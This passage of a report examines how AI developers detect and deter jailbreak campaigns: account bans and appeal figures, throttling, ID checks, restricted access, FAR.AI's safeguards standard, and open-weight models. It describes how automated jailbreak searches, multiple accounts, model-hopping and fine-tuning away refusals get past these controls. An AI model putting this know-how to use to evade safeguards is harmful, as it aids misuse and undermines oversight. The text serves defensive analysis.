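Services may not yet be able to do this fast enough. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines a related problem, in which a rival copies a model by training on its answers. Judging from public reports, its authors think existing defences that examine batches of requests probably detect such copying only in hindsight. They add that related requests are hard to find when attackers use many accounts in different places. Detection in hindsight can still end a long campaign, but it comes too late to stop a short one that has already succeeded.

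### What developers report

Developers describe their enforcement in much less detail than their filters. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. Over the same period, it received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of the number appealed. In the previous six months, it reversed 1,700 bans after 52,000 appeals, about 3%.

These figures show enforcement on a large scale, but they don't measure how well it stops jailbreaks. Anthropic also bans accounts for breaking its terms of service or signing up from an unsupported location, and the total doesn't separate these bans from bans for attacking the model. The 11% figure also isn't the share of all bans that were mistakes, because people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal, and some people whom Anthropic banned wrongly may not have appealed.

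Anthropic can throttle a customer (slow or limit their requests) instead of banning them, according to ConductAtlas' *Safeguards Team Monitoring and Enforcement*, an archived extract from Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic has also started checking identities. *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* (2026) reports that the company planned to ask for photo identification and a selfie from July 2026 when it suspected abuse or an underage user. That should make replacement accounts harder to get, but the rule doesn't cover business customers or anyone using the programming interface (API), which is the natural route for an automated attack.

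OpenAI describes a gradual process for companies that build products on GPT-5. If a company's account repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, it cuts off the company's access to the model. The delay gives an honest company time to find the customer responsible, but it could also give an automated attack time to use all 90 of its queries, although the errors might interfere. The AI Brief's *Our commitment to community safety*, a summary of an OpenAI post, mentions banning a ChatGPT user's other accounts and trying to stop them from opening new ones.

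For the most dangerous abilities, a developer can decide in advance who gets any attempts. When OpenAI prepared to release its Astra model in September 2026, it gave only a small group of testers full access to the model's cybersecurity abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted-access programme. OpenAI planned to widen access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Restricting access avoids having to spot attackers among millions of strangers, but it shuts out honest users who haven't been vetted.

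In June 2026, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* set out a strategy that combines filters with monitoring. Anthropic doubts that any provider can currently prevent every jailbreak. It aims to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to detect and shut down successful ones quickly. It therefore keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days so investigators can search it, though this policy has lost it some goodwill with customers.

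Few measurements of account-level detection are public. The developers' documents above don't give the share of jailbreak campaigns they catch, the number of attempts an attacker makes before a ban, or how often banned attackers return. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds a similar gap in safety evaluations, which largely test the model and leave out access controls and monitoring after release. Menon and Cheng's step-discounted score assumes that extra queries expose an attacker, but they don't establish how well any particular detection method works.

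In one real case from attack research, Anthropic noticed h4rm3l's automated search and filtered the researchers' account. The search still found a strong attack on Claude 3 Haiku, so the detection came too late or did too little to stop the campaign.

### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards with its leaderboard in July 2026. To meet version 1.0, a developer must use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards so that no known or easily discovered example of the listed jailbreaks reliably produces usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The listed jailbreaks are the techniques that FAR.AI combined in its tests. Timm and colleagues argue that any frontier developer could meet the standard with publicly described defences that its competitors already use. They stress that meeting it doesn't guarantee that a model is secure.

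Like FAR.AI's tests, the standard covers only fixed attacks. Timm and colleagues left attacks such as GCG for a later version because searching against a live model is too expensive to repeat across thousands of combinations. They acknowledge that these attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models. A model could therefore meet the standard and still be vulnerable to PAIR or TAP.

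Their recommendations also concentrate on judging content. They advise developers to monitor the model's reasoning and activations, filter prompts and answers, train the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and test combinations of jailbreaks. They want filters to take earlier turns of a conversation into account. They don't recommend rate limits, account suspension or identity checks.

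Account enforcement could nevertheless change their cost estimates considerably, because the formula has no term for detection. Their random search on Grok 4.5 used about 635 screening requests for each universal jailbreak it found, all asking for help with weapons or cyberattacks. If each request had a 0.5% chance of getting the account closed, an attacker would have about a 4% chance of sending all 635 from one account. The $58 average therefore applies to an attacker who is not interrupted. Replacement accounts would add to the cost, but how much depends on how easily the attacker can get them.

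### Models that anyone can download

None of these measures protects a model once an attacker has downloaded its weights. The attacker runs the model on a private computer, so no provider can count the failures or close an account. In the formula, *d* is zero and the eventual chance of success is 100% for any *p* above zero, so even a request that works once in 10,000 attempts will succeed given enough computing time.

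Attackers don't have to rely on repeated attempts when a model's weights are public. The UK's AI Security Institute considers access controls and other safeguards around such a model largely infeasible. Safeguards inside the model also become much harder to maintain, because users can remove its refusals with further training or design attacks with full knowledge of how it works.

The developer of an open model can still monitor its own hosted service, and other companies that rent out access to the model can monitor theirs. Some attackers will have to use these services because the largest models need expensive hardware. But an attacker who loses access to one service can move to another, and attackers can switch between closed models in the same way. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a race in which an attacker tries one model after another until they give up, attract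 attention or find one that is weak enough. Unless providers share what they detect, each one sees only the attempts made on its own service.
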